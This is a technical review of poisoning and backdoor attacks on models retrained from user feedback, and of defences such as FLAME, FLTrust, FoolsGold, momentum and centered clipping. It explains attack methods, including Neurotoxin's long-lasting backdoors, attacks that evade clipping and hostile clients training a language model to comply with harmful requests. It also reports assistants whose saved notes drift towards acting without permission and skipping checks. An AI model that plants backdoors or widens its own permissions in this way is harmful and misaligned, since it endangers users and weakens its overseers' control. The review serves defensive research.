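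None of the countries was hostile. Under the lowest-reward rule, one hostile group could veto any answer by giving it a low reward. Under the adaptive scheme, a group with a past score of 0.5 gets about 55 times the weight of a group with 0.9, so an attacker would gain influence by always appearing dissatisfied.

If a provider trains separate reward models on different groups of accounts, these results favour assigning accounts to the groups at random. Each model then learns from some Icelandic speakers and some pharmacists, and the median of the models' predictions can still reflect them. If the provider grouped accounts by language, the median would not reflect any language whose model disagreed with most of the others.

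### The argument that large models cannot be made safe

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that large models trained on users' data cannot be both highly accurate and secure, partly because it is difficult to tell minorities from attackers.

- **Accuracy requires unverified text.** English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. A billion people who type 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade.
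- **Some of the authors are fake.** Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.
- **Honest users disagree however much they write.** They would complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names.
- **Training averages users' updates over and over.** A method that could solve every learning problem securely could also compute an average securely, so any limit on secure averages is a limit on secure learning.

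The limit they use comes from another pair of indistinguishable cases. Suppose N users, f of them hostile, send vectors of length at most Δ, with N − f vectors at one end of the permitted range and f at the other. The f vectors may come from the hostile users, or the hostile users may all be in the majority. The honest average differs between the two cases by 2fΔ/(N − f), so every rule has an error of at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

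El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. They calculate that with a trillion parameters and one hostile user in a thousand, the squared error cannot fall below about a million. They also say that poisoned data can do as much harm as a hand-written gradient, which some of them had already proved for simple models. They accept that secure learning is possible if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same source, but few chatbot users supply data like that.

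The proof is sound and covers rules not yet invented. Its assumptions fit a deployed chatbot fairly well, since users disagree, some accounts are fake and most people leave little feedback. It is less clear what the limit means in practice.

In the same example, the unavoidable squared error of a million is an error of 1,000. An update can be as long as a million, so this error is a thousandth of the maximum length, the same as the hostile share. Plain averaging of updates no longer than Δ has an error of at most 2fΔ/N, about twice the unavoidable error. The theorem therefore implies that no rule can improve much in the worst case on a length limit, which already keeps the error in proportion to the number of attackers. This is only partly reassuring, because a small change can hold a backdoor and attackers can push in the same direction for many rounds.

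The theorem also assumes that the server has only the vectors. A provider can also look at the accounts and conversations behind them, which may distinguish an honest minority from a group of attackers even if their updates do not. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying that each account belongs to a real person. That would not stop real people acting in bad faith, but it would make it harder for attackers to control a large share of accounts.

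Much of the disagreement between users may also be avoidable. Icelandic and Portuguese speakers have different conversations, and one large model can serve both. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the lower bound disappears if a single set of parameters suits every honest client. Honest gradients then shrink towards zero as training succeeds, and a hostile update becomes easy to spot. The proof holds only if the remaining disagreement is small relative to the average gradient, though the limit is looser when fewer clients are hostile. The result does not help when people give opposite ratings to the same reply to the same prompt. The tennis example is such a case unless the conversation reveals whom the user admires.

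A provider that retrains an existing model has less accuracy to lose than one that starts from nothing. Cursor's retraining brought Composer only modest gains, so strict limits on each account's influence would sacrifice little. Tencent's code-completion model improved much more, so it would lose more under the same limits. The original model still learned from enormous amounts of text by strangers, and the argument of El-Mhamdi and colleagues applies more strongly to that stage.

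So the thesis rules out perfect accuracy with untrusted users, but a provider may still be able to retrain safely enough to be useful. The unavoidable error depends on the share of hostile users among those whose feedback bears on a question. On a rare topic, that share can be much higher than it is among all accounts.

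## Screening out suspicious contributions

A server can also try to identify hostile clients and drop their updates, or give them less weight, before averaging. A good screen lowers the hostile share, which reduces the error that no aggregation rule can avoid. But every screen also catches some honest clients, and unusual ones are the most likely to be caught.

### Updates that point away from the majority

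*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) screens updates by direction before clipping them and adding noise. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them and ranges from 0 for updates that point the same way to 2 for opposites. Scaling an update up does not change its angle, so sending a longer one does not help an attacker at this step. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then looks for one dense group that contains more than half of the updates, and the server rejects everything outside it.

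Earlier screens split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one, which throws away honest updates when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also send a few random updates as decoys, which form the smaller group while the backdoored updates stay with the honest ones. FLAME can reject any number of separate outliers, so decoys don't help the attacker.

Most of the updates FLAME rejects may come from honest clients. In a test on a model trained on Reddit comments, every update it accepted came from an honest client, but only 22% of those it rejected were hostile. The hostile share of rejected updates was 24% on CIFAR10 and 60% on network traffic from household devices. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, presumably because the remaining honest clients could stand in for the rejected ones, though fewer clients can do so for users with rare needs.

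An attacker can also close the gap between honest and poisoned updates. In a test with 200 clients, Nguyen and colleagues made 80 hostile and gave each of those a random share of poisoned data between 5% and 20%. The filter rejected none of the hostile clients but, judging by the published rates, about 80 of the 120 honest ones, so two-thirds of the accepted updates were hostile. The backdoor worked every time with the filter alone, but never when clipping and noise were added.

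The filter is still useful because it can reduce the noise needed to remove a backdoor. In another test, with 40 of 100 clients hostile, noise strong enough to remove the backdoor by itself cut accuracy to 54%. After filtering and clipping, a tenth as much noise removed the backdoor, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

This screen works poorly when updates are noisy. If the noise in each account's update is ten times as long as the true update, the updates from two honest users who want exactly the same thing have a cosine similarity of about 0.01. A provider would have to average updates over groups of accounts first, which would make a hostile account harder to detect.

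### Agreement with data the server trusts

The other clients are a poor standard of comparison if many of them are hostile. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset of its own, about 100 examples, and compute its own update u_0 from it in every round. Each client's update u_i then gets a trust score, the cosine of its angle with u_0, with negative values set to zero:

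score_i = max(0, (u_i · u_0) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_0‖))

The server rescales every update to the length of u_0 and takes the average weighted by the scores:

result = Σ score_i · (‖u_0‖/‖u_i‖) · u_i / Σ score_i

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Client | Update sent | Score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
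| Honest, writes in Icelandic | (0, 0.5) | 0 | none |
| Hostile | (−20, 0) | 0 | none |

The result is (0.8, 0). The hostile client's −20 has no effect, but neither does the Icelandic speaker's update, because it concerns a parameter that the server's data do not affect. If the hostile client instead sends (12, 16), which points partly in the same direction as the server's update, it scores 0.6 and moves the second parameter, giving a result of about (0.75, 0.22).

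Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of clients hostile, including against an attack tailored to FLTrust by someone who knew every update. FLTrust's error rate was never more than four percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack, and backdoors worked at most 3% of the time. On one version of the digit task, FLTrust tolerated up to 90% hostile clients. Clients' data still improved the model, since training only on the server's 100 digits gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

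These results depend on the server's data resembling everyone else's. On CIFAR10, the attack designed against FLTrust produced an error rate of 20% when the trusted images were balanced and 68% when 60% of them came from a single class. At 80%, the model did no better than chance even without an attack. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues was also less favourable, with targeted attacks on handwritten digits succeeding 19% of the time. An update that plants a backdoor can also teach the model its ordinary task, so it may point in much the same direction as the server's update.

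According to Cao and colleagues, Google has had employees type on Gboard to produce a clean dataset. A chatbot provider could similarly use ratings from its paid annotators, but users would then gain influence by agreeing with the annotators, and the provider collects users' feedback partly to learn what its annotators miss. The scores also favour heavy users. An honest account whose noise is ten times as long as its true update scores at most about 0.1. An attacker could leave thousands of ratings that follow the provider's published guidelines, mix in a few poisoned ones, and score perhaps 0.5. The poisoned ratings would then get five times the honest account's weight.

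### Clients that are too much alike

FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), treats similarity between clients as suspicious, the opposite of FLAME. It assumes that one person running many accounts for one purpose will send similar updates, while honest clients with different data will not. The server adds up each client's updates over all the rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, looking mainly at the output layer, whose parameters most directly determine the predictions. It then gives less weight to clients that closely resemble others.

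FoolsGold needs no honest majority and no estimate of the number of attackers. If 90 of 100 clients send the same update, the median is that update, whereas FoolsGold gives those 90 clients very little weight. According to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), a "pardoning" step restores weight to honest clients that happen to resemble a suspicious one. The server then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest.

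FoolsGold fails when honest clients also resemble one another. In the FLAME tests, it removed the backdoor completely on Reddit comments, where people write about different things, but the backdoor worked every time on CIFAR10 and on traffic from household devices. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark on handwritten digits, models protected by FoolsGold averaged 50% ordinary accuracy under targeted attacks, compared with 90% for models using plain averaging.

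FoolsGold gives less weight to contributors whose updates resemble each other, so it relies on honest users being varied. A provider's users usually are, but three hundred students on the same programming course may ask a coding assistant the same question on the same evening and accept the same answer, and FoolsGold could then reduce their weight. It would also give full weight to a lone attacker, whose updates resemble nobody else's, and to a coordinated group whose accounts imitate independent users.

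The comparison itself is practical. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* criticises FoolsGold for its memory use and for comparing every pair of contributors, but a provider could keep a running total of each account's updates after a random projection. At 4,000 two-byte numbers per account, the totals for a million accounts take 8 gigabytes.

### Clients that depart from their own past

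FLDetector checks whether each client behaves consistently over time. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that the server uses earlier rounds to predict what a client should send next and flags the client if its actual models keep diverging from the predictions. An honest client trains on roughly the same data each time, so its updates should change smoothly as the shared model changes, while updates that an attacker writes by hand don't have to.

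*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested FLDetector and found that it often could not identify hostile clients accurately because honest clients' data differed so much. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports that detection methods in general often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers are trying to plant backdoors and others to wreck the model. It proposes SafeFL, in which the server generates its own test data during training.

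FLDetector has a more basic weakness for a deployed model. The provider computes every update itself by ordinary training, so an account that has left poisoned ratings from its first day will look consistent. It would be better at detecting stolen or bought accounts, because their behaviour changes suddenly, but it would also flag a programmer who changes jobs and starts using a new language. Most accounts would have too little history to predict anything from. The phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model took part only a little over twice each on average.

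*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* suggests looking for attackers after the damage appears. Its method, FLForensics, starts from an input that the finished model misclassifies and uses stored training records to find the clients responsible. It identified them almost perfectly in every experiment, and on CIFAR10 it flagged no honest clients. A version that used only the misclassified input flagged more than 10% of them. The method would suit a provider, which could easily store its training data and intermediate models, but the provider has to learn of the bad behaviour first.

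### Updates the server cannot see

All of these screens need the individual updates, which a federated server may not have. Someone who sees a phone's update can sometimes work out facts about the data used to compute it, so many systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

A simple version hides each update by adding or subtracting random numbers that cancel out when the updates are summed. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers are 5 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 7 for B and C.

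- A sends 0.8 + 5 − 3 = 2.8.
- B sends 1.0 − 5 + 7 = 3.0.
- C sends 1.2 + 3 − 7 = −2.8.

The three messages add up to 3.0, the correct sum. In practice the secret numbers come from such a wide range that a single message reveals nothing about the update inside it.

If C is hostile and masks an update of −20 instead of 1.2, it sends −24 and the sum is −18.2. The server can detect that something is wrong but not which client caused it. It also can't clip C's update, and if it asks clients to clip their own, a hacked phone will not do so.

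One partial answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets a client convince the server of a fact about its hidden update without revealing anything else. The client proves that its update's length is at most the limit τ, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. This restores the guarantee of norm clipping but not the screens, because a short update can still carry a backdoor.

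Another answer is to split the trust between servers. In the private version of FLAME, each client breaks its update into two random-looking parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of two servers. The servers then compute the distances, clusters and clipped average together, without either seeing an update. Nguyen and colleagues had to replace HDBSCAN with a simpler algorithm because it was too inefficient to run this way. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several similar schemes, including one with three servers that each hold two of three parts. These schemes keep updates secret only if the servers don't share the parts they hold.

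A provider that already stores its users' conversations would face this conflict only if it trained on conversations it had promised nobody could read. It could then screen them inside the kind of sealed hardware Google now uses to compute updates, but no employee could read a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right.

### Tests on federated language models

Hostile clients can train a language model to comply with harmful requests, a threat that image classifiers don't face. Ye and colleagues studied this attack in 2024 for federated instruction tuning, in which clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions. Their hostile clients trained on harmful examples that a language model had generated automatically, so the attack took little effort.

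In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) built on that work with newer models. They simulated ten clients, each with 500 examples, training a small adapter for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Honest clients had real chatbot conversations, and hostile ones had harmful requests with compliant answers. Training ran for 100 rounds, each with three clients picked at random. They then measured how often the model replied safely to harmful requests, once by matching patterns in the text and once with another language model as judge.

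With no hostile clients, the judge rated 76% of replies safe. That fell to 21% with two hostile clients out of ten, and to 15% with three.

Their defence is a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a client is malicious from how its training changed the adapter in the model's first layer. They trained the classifier beforehand on labelled examples of honest and harmful training. The server gives less weight to clients with high probabilities, and skips the round if nearly all clients look malicious. In the strongest version, each client also trains a second adapter that never enters the shared model, so the updates given to the classifier stay comparable from one round to the next.

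The table gives the share of safe replies with three hostile clients, for one of the four pairs of datasets. Qwen2.5 7B is a similar-sized model from Alibaba.

| Defence | Llama, patterns | Llama, judge | Qwen, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 51.7% | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 20.6% | 59.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 11.4% | 43.5% |
| FoolsGold | 53.3% | 18.1% | 61.0% |
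| FLAME | 52.5% | 18.5% | 61.2% |
| Classifier on the client's final update | 84.4% | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Classifier with second adapter | 91.9% | 77.1% | 96.9% |
| No hostile clients | 90.8% | 75.8% | 96.2% |

The classifier with the second adapter restored safety to its level without an attack, and the score on a standard helpfulness test stayed about the same. Training took five minutes longer than the usual two hours and 35 minutes. The simpler classifier was much less reliable. On Qwen, it did worse than Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME.

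The older methods were unlikely to do well in this test. With three clients in a round, Multi-Krum's guarantee does not cover even one attacker. FLAME needs an honest majority, but when the server draws three clients from a pool of seven honest and three hostile ones, hostile clients are the majority in about 18% of rounds. The results show that these defences are unsafe in tiny federations, but provide little evidence about how they would work for a provider that trains on 10,000 accounts at once.

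The classifier had advantages that a real defender would lack. Its training examples came from the same collections as the attackers' data, and the hostile clients trained only on harmful text. An attacker who mixed in ordinary conversations, as in the FLAME test, would be harder to spot. Tao and colleagues report that every client must start from the same random adapter as the classifier's training examples, and that a classifier built for one model may not work on another. As training changed the shared model, the versions without a second adapter became less accurate, so the server fixed each client's weight after 20 rounds. An attacker who behaved well for those rounds would keep a good weight for the remaining 80.

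In a federation, a hacked client could also train the second adapter on clean data and the real one on harmful data. A provider would avoid this problem by training both adapters itself on the same conversations. But its users rarely supply 500 examples each, and the classifier might find only noise in an account with three ratings.

Li and colleagues screened updates to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models by how groups of clients relate to one another, instead of comparing them in pairs. Their server links related updates, passes information along the links, and reduces the weight of updates that do not fit with the rest or with saved earlier versions of the model. Compared with existing defences, the method raised accuracy by 1.2% on sorting news stories and questions by topic, and lowered perplexity by 13%. The gain in accuracy is small, and sorting text by topic is very different from answering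 chatbot users.

### What a provider can check

A provider can screen what produced an update as well as the update itself. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that a central trainer may have records of where its data came from, training logs and control over the whole process.

Tao and colleagues' hostile clients trained on openly harmful answers. A provider could use a safety classifier to find such conversations and leave them out of training, without computing any updates. This works even for an account with only one rating. It would also exclude some conversations from security researchers and crime novelists, and it would miss poisoned feedback that looks ordinary.

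**Account history.** The provider knows an account's age, whether anyone pays for it, and what it was previously used for. Praise for one obscure library is less suspicious from an account that has been used to write Python for two years than from one that was opened last week and has been used for nothing else.

Unusual timing is a reason to look more closely at contributions. For example, forty accounts might send the same prompt within an hour, or a programmer might accept every long suggestion within a tenth of a second, which is too fast to have read it.

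The provider can also count the accounts that supply feedback on each topic. If only six accounts provide all the accepted suggestions for a library, the provider can check those accounts by hand before training, or wait for more accounts to contribute. This focuses the checks on topics where a few attackers could do the most damage, and it doesn't depend on their updates looking strange.

### False alarms among a million accounts

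A screen that works well in a test with 30% hostile clients can be nearly useless when hostile accounts are rare. Let p be the hostile share of accounts, t the share of hostile accounts that the screen catches and f the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged accounts that are really hostile is then

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

In the Llama test in the table, Tao and colleagues' classifier on the final update caught every hostile update and wrongly flagged 7.5% of honest ones. With p = 0.3, about 85% of the flagged clients would be hostile. Now suppose a provider has a million accounts, and that 1,000 of them are hostile. That is 0.1%, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. If the screen still catches all 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on f:

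| Honest accounts flagged by mistake (f) | Number of honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 74,925 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |

At 7.5%, reviewing each flagged account for five minutes would take about 6,300 hours, or three people's work for a year.

The classifier with the second adapter made no false alarms in the same test, but the published percentages imply that the test included only about 40 honest updates (7.5% is three out of 40). Finding no false alarms among 40 updates is consistent with a true rate as high as 7%. A test of that size is too small to show whether a screen belongs in the top or bottom row of the table.

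Frequent retraining makes false flags a bigger problem. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year. If a screen had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest account in each round, independently of other rounds, an account that took part in every round would have an 83% chance of being flagged at least once in the year. In practice the mistakes would probably not be independent, because the screen would repeatedly flag the same unusual users and rarely flag most others.

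Combining two kinds of evidence helps a lot if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a check of account history and timing catches 80% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among the accounts in the first row, it would flag 800 hostile accounts and about 750 honest ones, so just over half of those flagged would be hostile, instead of 1.3%. Two checks on the updates themselves would help less, because if one wrongly flags an Icelandic speaker's update, the other probably will too.

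Because so many flagged accounts belong to honest users, a provider should usually leave a flagged account's feedback out of one round of training rather than close the account. Losing a random 7.5% of honest feedback harms the model very little, but losing most of the Icelandic feedback would make it much worse for Icelandic speakers. The provider should therefore also check how often the screen flags each language and type of user.

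## Slow drift over many update rounds

Norm clipping, the median and Krum treat each round separately, so an attacker whose updates get through in one round can send similar updates in the next. The harm from a single round may be too small to notice, but it can accumulate because each round starts from the model the previous one altered. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that rules that ignore earlier rounds can never fully recover, however long training continues.

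### Why a rule without memory keeps an error

The theorem covers every method that would produce the same model if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round. That includes plain averaging, norm clipping, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the final error is at least of the order of

δσ²/μ

The error is the gap between the model's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and the lowest possible loss. δ is the share of clients that are hostile, σ² is the variance of honest updates around the true gradient, and μ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The formula does not include the number of rounds, so longer training does not reduce the error.

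The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose a model has one parameter and 10,000 clients. In the first situation, all clients are honest but the data are noisy. In each round, every client has a 1% chance of sending an update that would move the parameter to 10, and otherwise sends one that would move it to 0. The best value is the average, 0.1. In the second situation, honest clients always send updates towards 0, so the best value is 0, and about 100 hostile clients per round send updates towards 10. Either way, the server receives about 9,900 updates towards 0 and 100 towards 10. Any value it chooses is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two situations.

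Knowing which client sent each update would reveal the difference. In the first situation the number of updates towards 10 varies by chance, so the proof assumes the attacker has 600 accounts, enough to be sure of matching it. If those accounts take turns, each sends an update towards 10 about 17 times in 100 rounds, while an honest client in the first situation does so about once.

This error arises even when all honest clients draw their data from the same source, because the noise in their updates hides a small bias. Keeping records across rounds can remove it, since the noise averages out. Records do not help in the same way with the error caused by honest users wanting opposite things, because their disagreement persists.

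The theorem proves only that a bad case exists, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) notes that it does not imply that every memoryless method fails on every problem. The floor is low when few clients are hostile, but for a given amount of noise it grows without limit as μ falls. μ is small where the data barely constrain a parameter.

### Giving each client a memory

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum for each client. Instead of its latest update u_i, client i sends a running average of its updates:

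m_i(t) = (1 − β) · u_i(t) + β · m_i(t − 1)

With β = 0.99, the average covers about 100 rounds. Noise in the honest updates changes direction from round to round, so averaging shrinks it to a tenth of its size or less, while an attacker's steady push stays the same size. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, a hostile value half a standard deviation from the honest average is hard to detect in any one round. After averaging, the same gap is at least five standard deviations, and a robust rule can deal with it.

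With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the squared gradient left after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(σ² · (1/n + δ) / T)

so attackers delay training but do not stop it. With 10,000 clients and 0.1% of them hostile, 1/n + δ is 11 times as large as 1/n. Training would need about 11 times as many rounds to get as far as it would without attackers, ignoring constants.

Karimireddy and colleagues pair momentum with centered clipping, which limits each update's distance from the previous round's result v:

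v + (1/n) · Σ (u_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖u_i − v‖)

In the earlier round of six clients, with v = 1.0 and a limit of 0.3, centered clipping leaves the five honest updates, from 0.8 to 1.2, unchanged. It counts the hostile −20 as 0.7, so the result is 0.95, compared with 0.63 for ordinary clipping at 1.2. The theorem still applies to centered clipping alone, because v describes the whole group and does not record which client sent which update. Without momentum, centered clipping also lost a lot of accuracy under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. In tests on CIFAR10 with 25 clients, usually 5 of them hostile, momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping did best in almost all experiments.

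Those 25 clients took part in every round, which few chatbot users do. Averaging over time cannot reduce the noise of an account that leaves one rating a year. Momentum also mixes new updates with ones computed for old versions of the model, and keeping a full running average for every account would take enormous storage. A provider could instead keep compressed running totals, as it could for FoolsGold, and give less weight to accounts whose totals grow steadily in one unusual direction.

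### The attack on centered clipping

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, argued that centered clipping gives a false sense of security. Earlier attacks placed their updates near the current honest average, which may be some way from v, so clipping shortened them. But the server sends every client the new model, so an attacker can work out v and add a small push at right angles to it. Clipping depends only on an update's distance from v, not its direction, so it leaves this nearby update unchanged. The poisoned result then becomes the next round's v.

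With 5 of 25 clients hostile and β = 0.99, the attack lowered accuracy under centered clipping by 5% to 7% on pictures of clothing, by nearly 35% on CIFAR10 and by 40% on CIFAR100, a version with 100 classes, when all clients' data came from the same source. When clients' data differed, it also lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean with momentum by about 35% on CIFAR10.

Özfatura and colleagues also showed that the damage comes from repetition. They took the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which usually defeats the trimmed mean, and reversed its direction every round, and training converged normally. Momentum makes repetition easier for the attacker because it keeps the honest updates, and so the attack's target, steady. In one setting, the hostile updates had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous result, against 0.2 for the honest ones, so a screen that rejected updates pointing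 away from the previous result would have rejected the honest clients.

Their fix, sequential clipping, divides the clients into small groups and clips one group's average at a time, moving the reference point after each. The attacker can no longer predict the reference point. On CIFAR10 with β = 0.9, this restored accuracy to nearly its level without an attack. It works less well if several hostile clients land in the same group.

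*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) found that differences in honest clients' data hurt per-client momentum most. Under one attack, a single momentum kept by the server did better than per-client momentum by 5.9 percentage points with 20% of clients hostile and by 6.7 points with 30%. The 2021 theorem still applies to server-side momentum, which does not record which client sent which update. Its better result suggests that differences between users can matter more in practice than the theorem's worst case.

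An ordinary user of a closed model can repeat the same feedback every day without knowing the honest updates or the reference point.

### When the attackers keep changing

Memory helps only if the same clients stay hostile. Suppose the attacker in the example with 10,000 clients could control a different 100 in each round. Each client would send an update towards 10 about once in 100 rounds, so a record of past updates could not distinguish it from an honest client with noisy data. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound then applies to every method, and convergence is impossible. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, so the defence depends partly on how hard it is to create fake accounts.

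*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) shows that training can converge almost as fast as with fixed attackers if the hostile group changes in no more than about √T of the T rounds. With more changes, the guarantee gets steadily worse. For 1,752 rounds over a year, √T is about 42, or one change every nine days, though the formula leaves out constants.

A long memory can backfire. An account that was stolen, used in an attack and then returned to its owner would keep its bad record for a long time, and a hostile account could hide behind a good record. Dorfman and colleagues therefore use a shorter memory. In each round, the server picks a batch size at random, usually small but occasionally very large, and uses the large batches to correct the bias that the small ones leave. This suits machines that can compute more gradients on request, but a user who has left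 three ratings cannot supply a thousand.

Random selection can also give hostile clients a majority in some rounds, even when they are a minority overall. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests an attack in which hostile clients wait for such a round and then send the difference between the starting model and the current one, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. With 5 of 20 clients hostile, neither the median nor the geometric median withstood this attack without clipping. A batch of 10,000 accounts would almost never have a hostile majority, but the few accounts that give feedback on an obscure library might.

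### A year of small pushes

A provider that releases a new model every five hours, as Cursor can, makes up to 1,752 releases a year. Suppose it makes one update per release, clips every account's update at length τ, weights accounts equally and uses η = 1. If 0.1% of the users in each round push the same way at full length, they move the model by at most τ/1,000 per round. Over the year, their direct contribution is

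1,752 × 0.001τ ≈ 1.75τ

which equals about 1.75 rounds in which every user pushed that way.

With 10,000 accounts per round, the noise from honest updates has a length of about τ/100, ten times the attackers' push. But noise in random directions accumulates with the square root of the number of rounds, while a steady push accumulates in proportion to it. The totals are equal after 100 rounds, or three weeks. After a year, the noise adds up to about 0.42τ and the push to 1.75τ.

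How much of the push remains depends on honest users' updates. Suppose each round of these updates removes a fixed share of the accumulated shift, because the shifted model serves those users worse.

| Share removed per round | Shift after a year | Time for half to fade once the attack stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01τ | 1.4 days |
| 1% | 0.1τ | 2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.83τ | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 1.61τ | 4 years |
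| None | 1.75τ | never |

An attempt to make a coding assistant worse at Python belongs near the top of the table, and an attempt to make it suggest insecure code for one obscure library belongs near the bottom. Honest users also have to notice the problem. If the insecure code runs correctly, they may accept it, and their feedback then pushes the model in the same direction as the attacker's.

### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

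Backdoors usually fade after the attacker stops sending updates. Each honest round may change some of the parameters that hold the backdoor, making it less likely to survive. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made backdoors last longer by putting them in parameters that honest updates barely change.

The attack relies on a few parameters accounting for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker finds the few per cent of parameters that changed most in the previous round's combined update, leaves those alone, and trains the backdoor into the rest.

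The Neurotoxin paper tests its attack on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments from 8,000 simulated devices, with 10 devices per round. The backdoor made the model complete phrases such as "people in Athens are" with an insult. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. The Neurotoxin version stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and still worked sometimes after 170. The server clipped updates throughout, at the tightest limit that did not slow training. In some tests, the attacker contributed only 40 updates out of up to 22,000. Across ten language and image tasks, Neurotoxin roughly doubled how long the best earlier backdoors lasted.

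At one round every five hours, 67 rounds take about two weeks. The comparison is loose, because a provider's round would draw on far more than ten people and a user can't choose which parameters to change. But choosing rare words and topics probably has a similar effect, because other people's feedback seldom changes the same parameters.

All of these backdoors eventually faded, so continued honest training offers some protection. This protection is weaker against an attacker who keeps an account and renews the backdoor from time to time.

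### Drift without an attacker

Ordinary training can also wear away behaviour that nobody meant to change. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, with 5,000 harmless examples of each. After each subject, they measured a safety score that averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is and how free of bias it is.

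| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

No single subject lowered the score by more than 18 points, but the five together lowered it by 66.5. The order of the subjects hardly mattered. Ordinary training on medicine, law and code left a score between 40.5 and 44.9 in every order.

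The size of the effect depends on the task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model safety training and then trained it on a new task. It complied with 66% of harmful requests after training on harmless school mathematics, 46% after programming, and 6% after judging the tone of film reviews. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes from such findings that the loss of safety is a structural property of further training and not just a result of bad data.

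These experiments show that removing every hostile user would not be enough to keep a model's behaviour fixed. They do not show how fast a large model would change under small updates every five hours, because they used small models from 2023 and thousands of chosen examples per step. Filtering out harmful text would not be enough to keep behaviour fixed either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies training examples that pair harmless questions, worded so that the model at first refuses them, with ordinary harmless answers. A model trained to answer these questions may also start answering harmful requests.

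User feedback could cause this drift without anyone planning it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes push back when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) mentions a real model whose developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, after which the model talked about goblins more often.

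Drift can occur even when the parameters stay fixed. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied personal assistants that keep notes between conversations. They simulated everyday conversations of 24 turns and scored how far the saved notes had shifted towards letting the assistant act without permission, use tools more freely and skip checks. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, ordinary conversations scored 5.47 on average, about the same as conversations containing one planted malicious instruction, which scored between 5.03 and 5.96. The assistants had apparently turned one-off requests into standing permissions. The conversations were artificial, but the effect also appeared in a smaller test based on real users' interactions.

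### Limits and tests against a fixed reference

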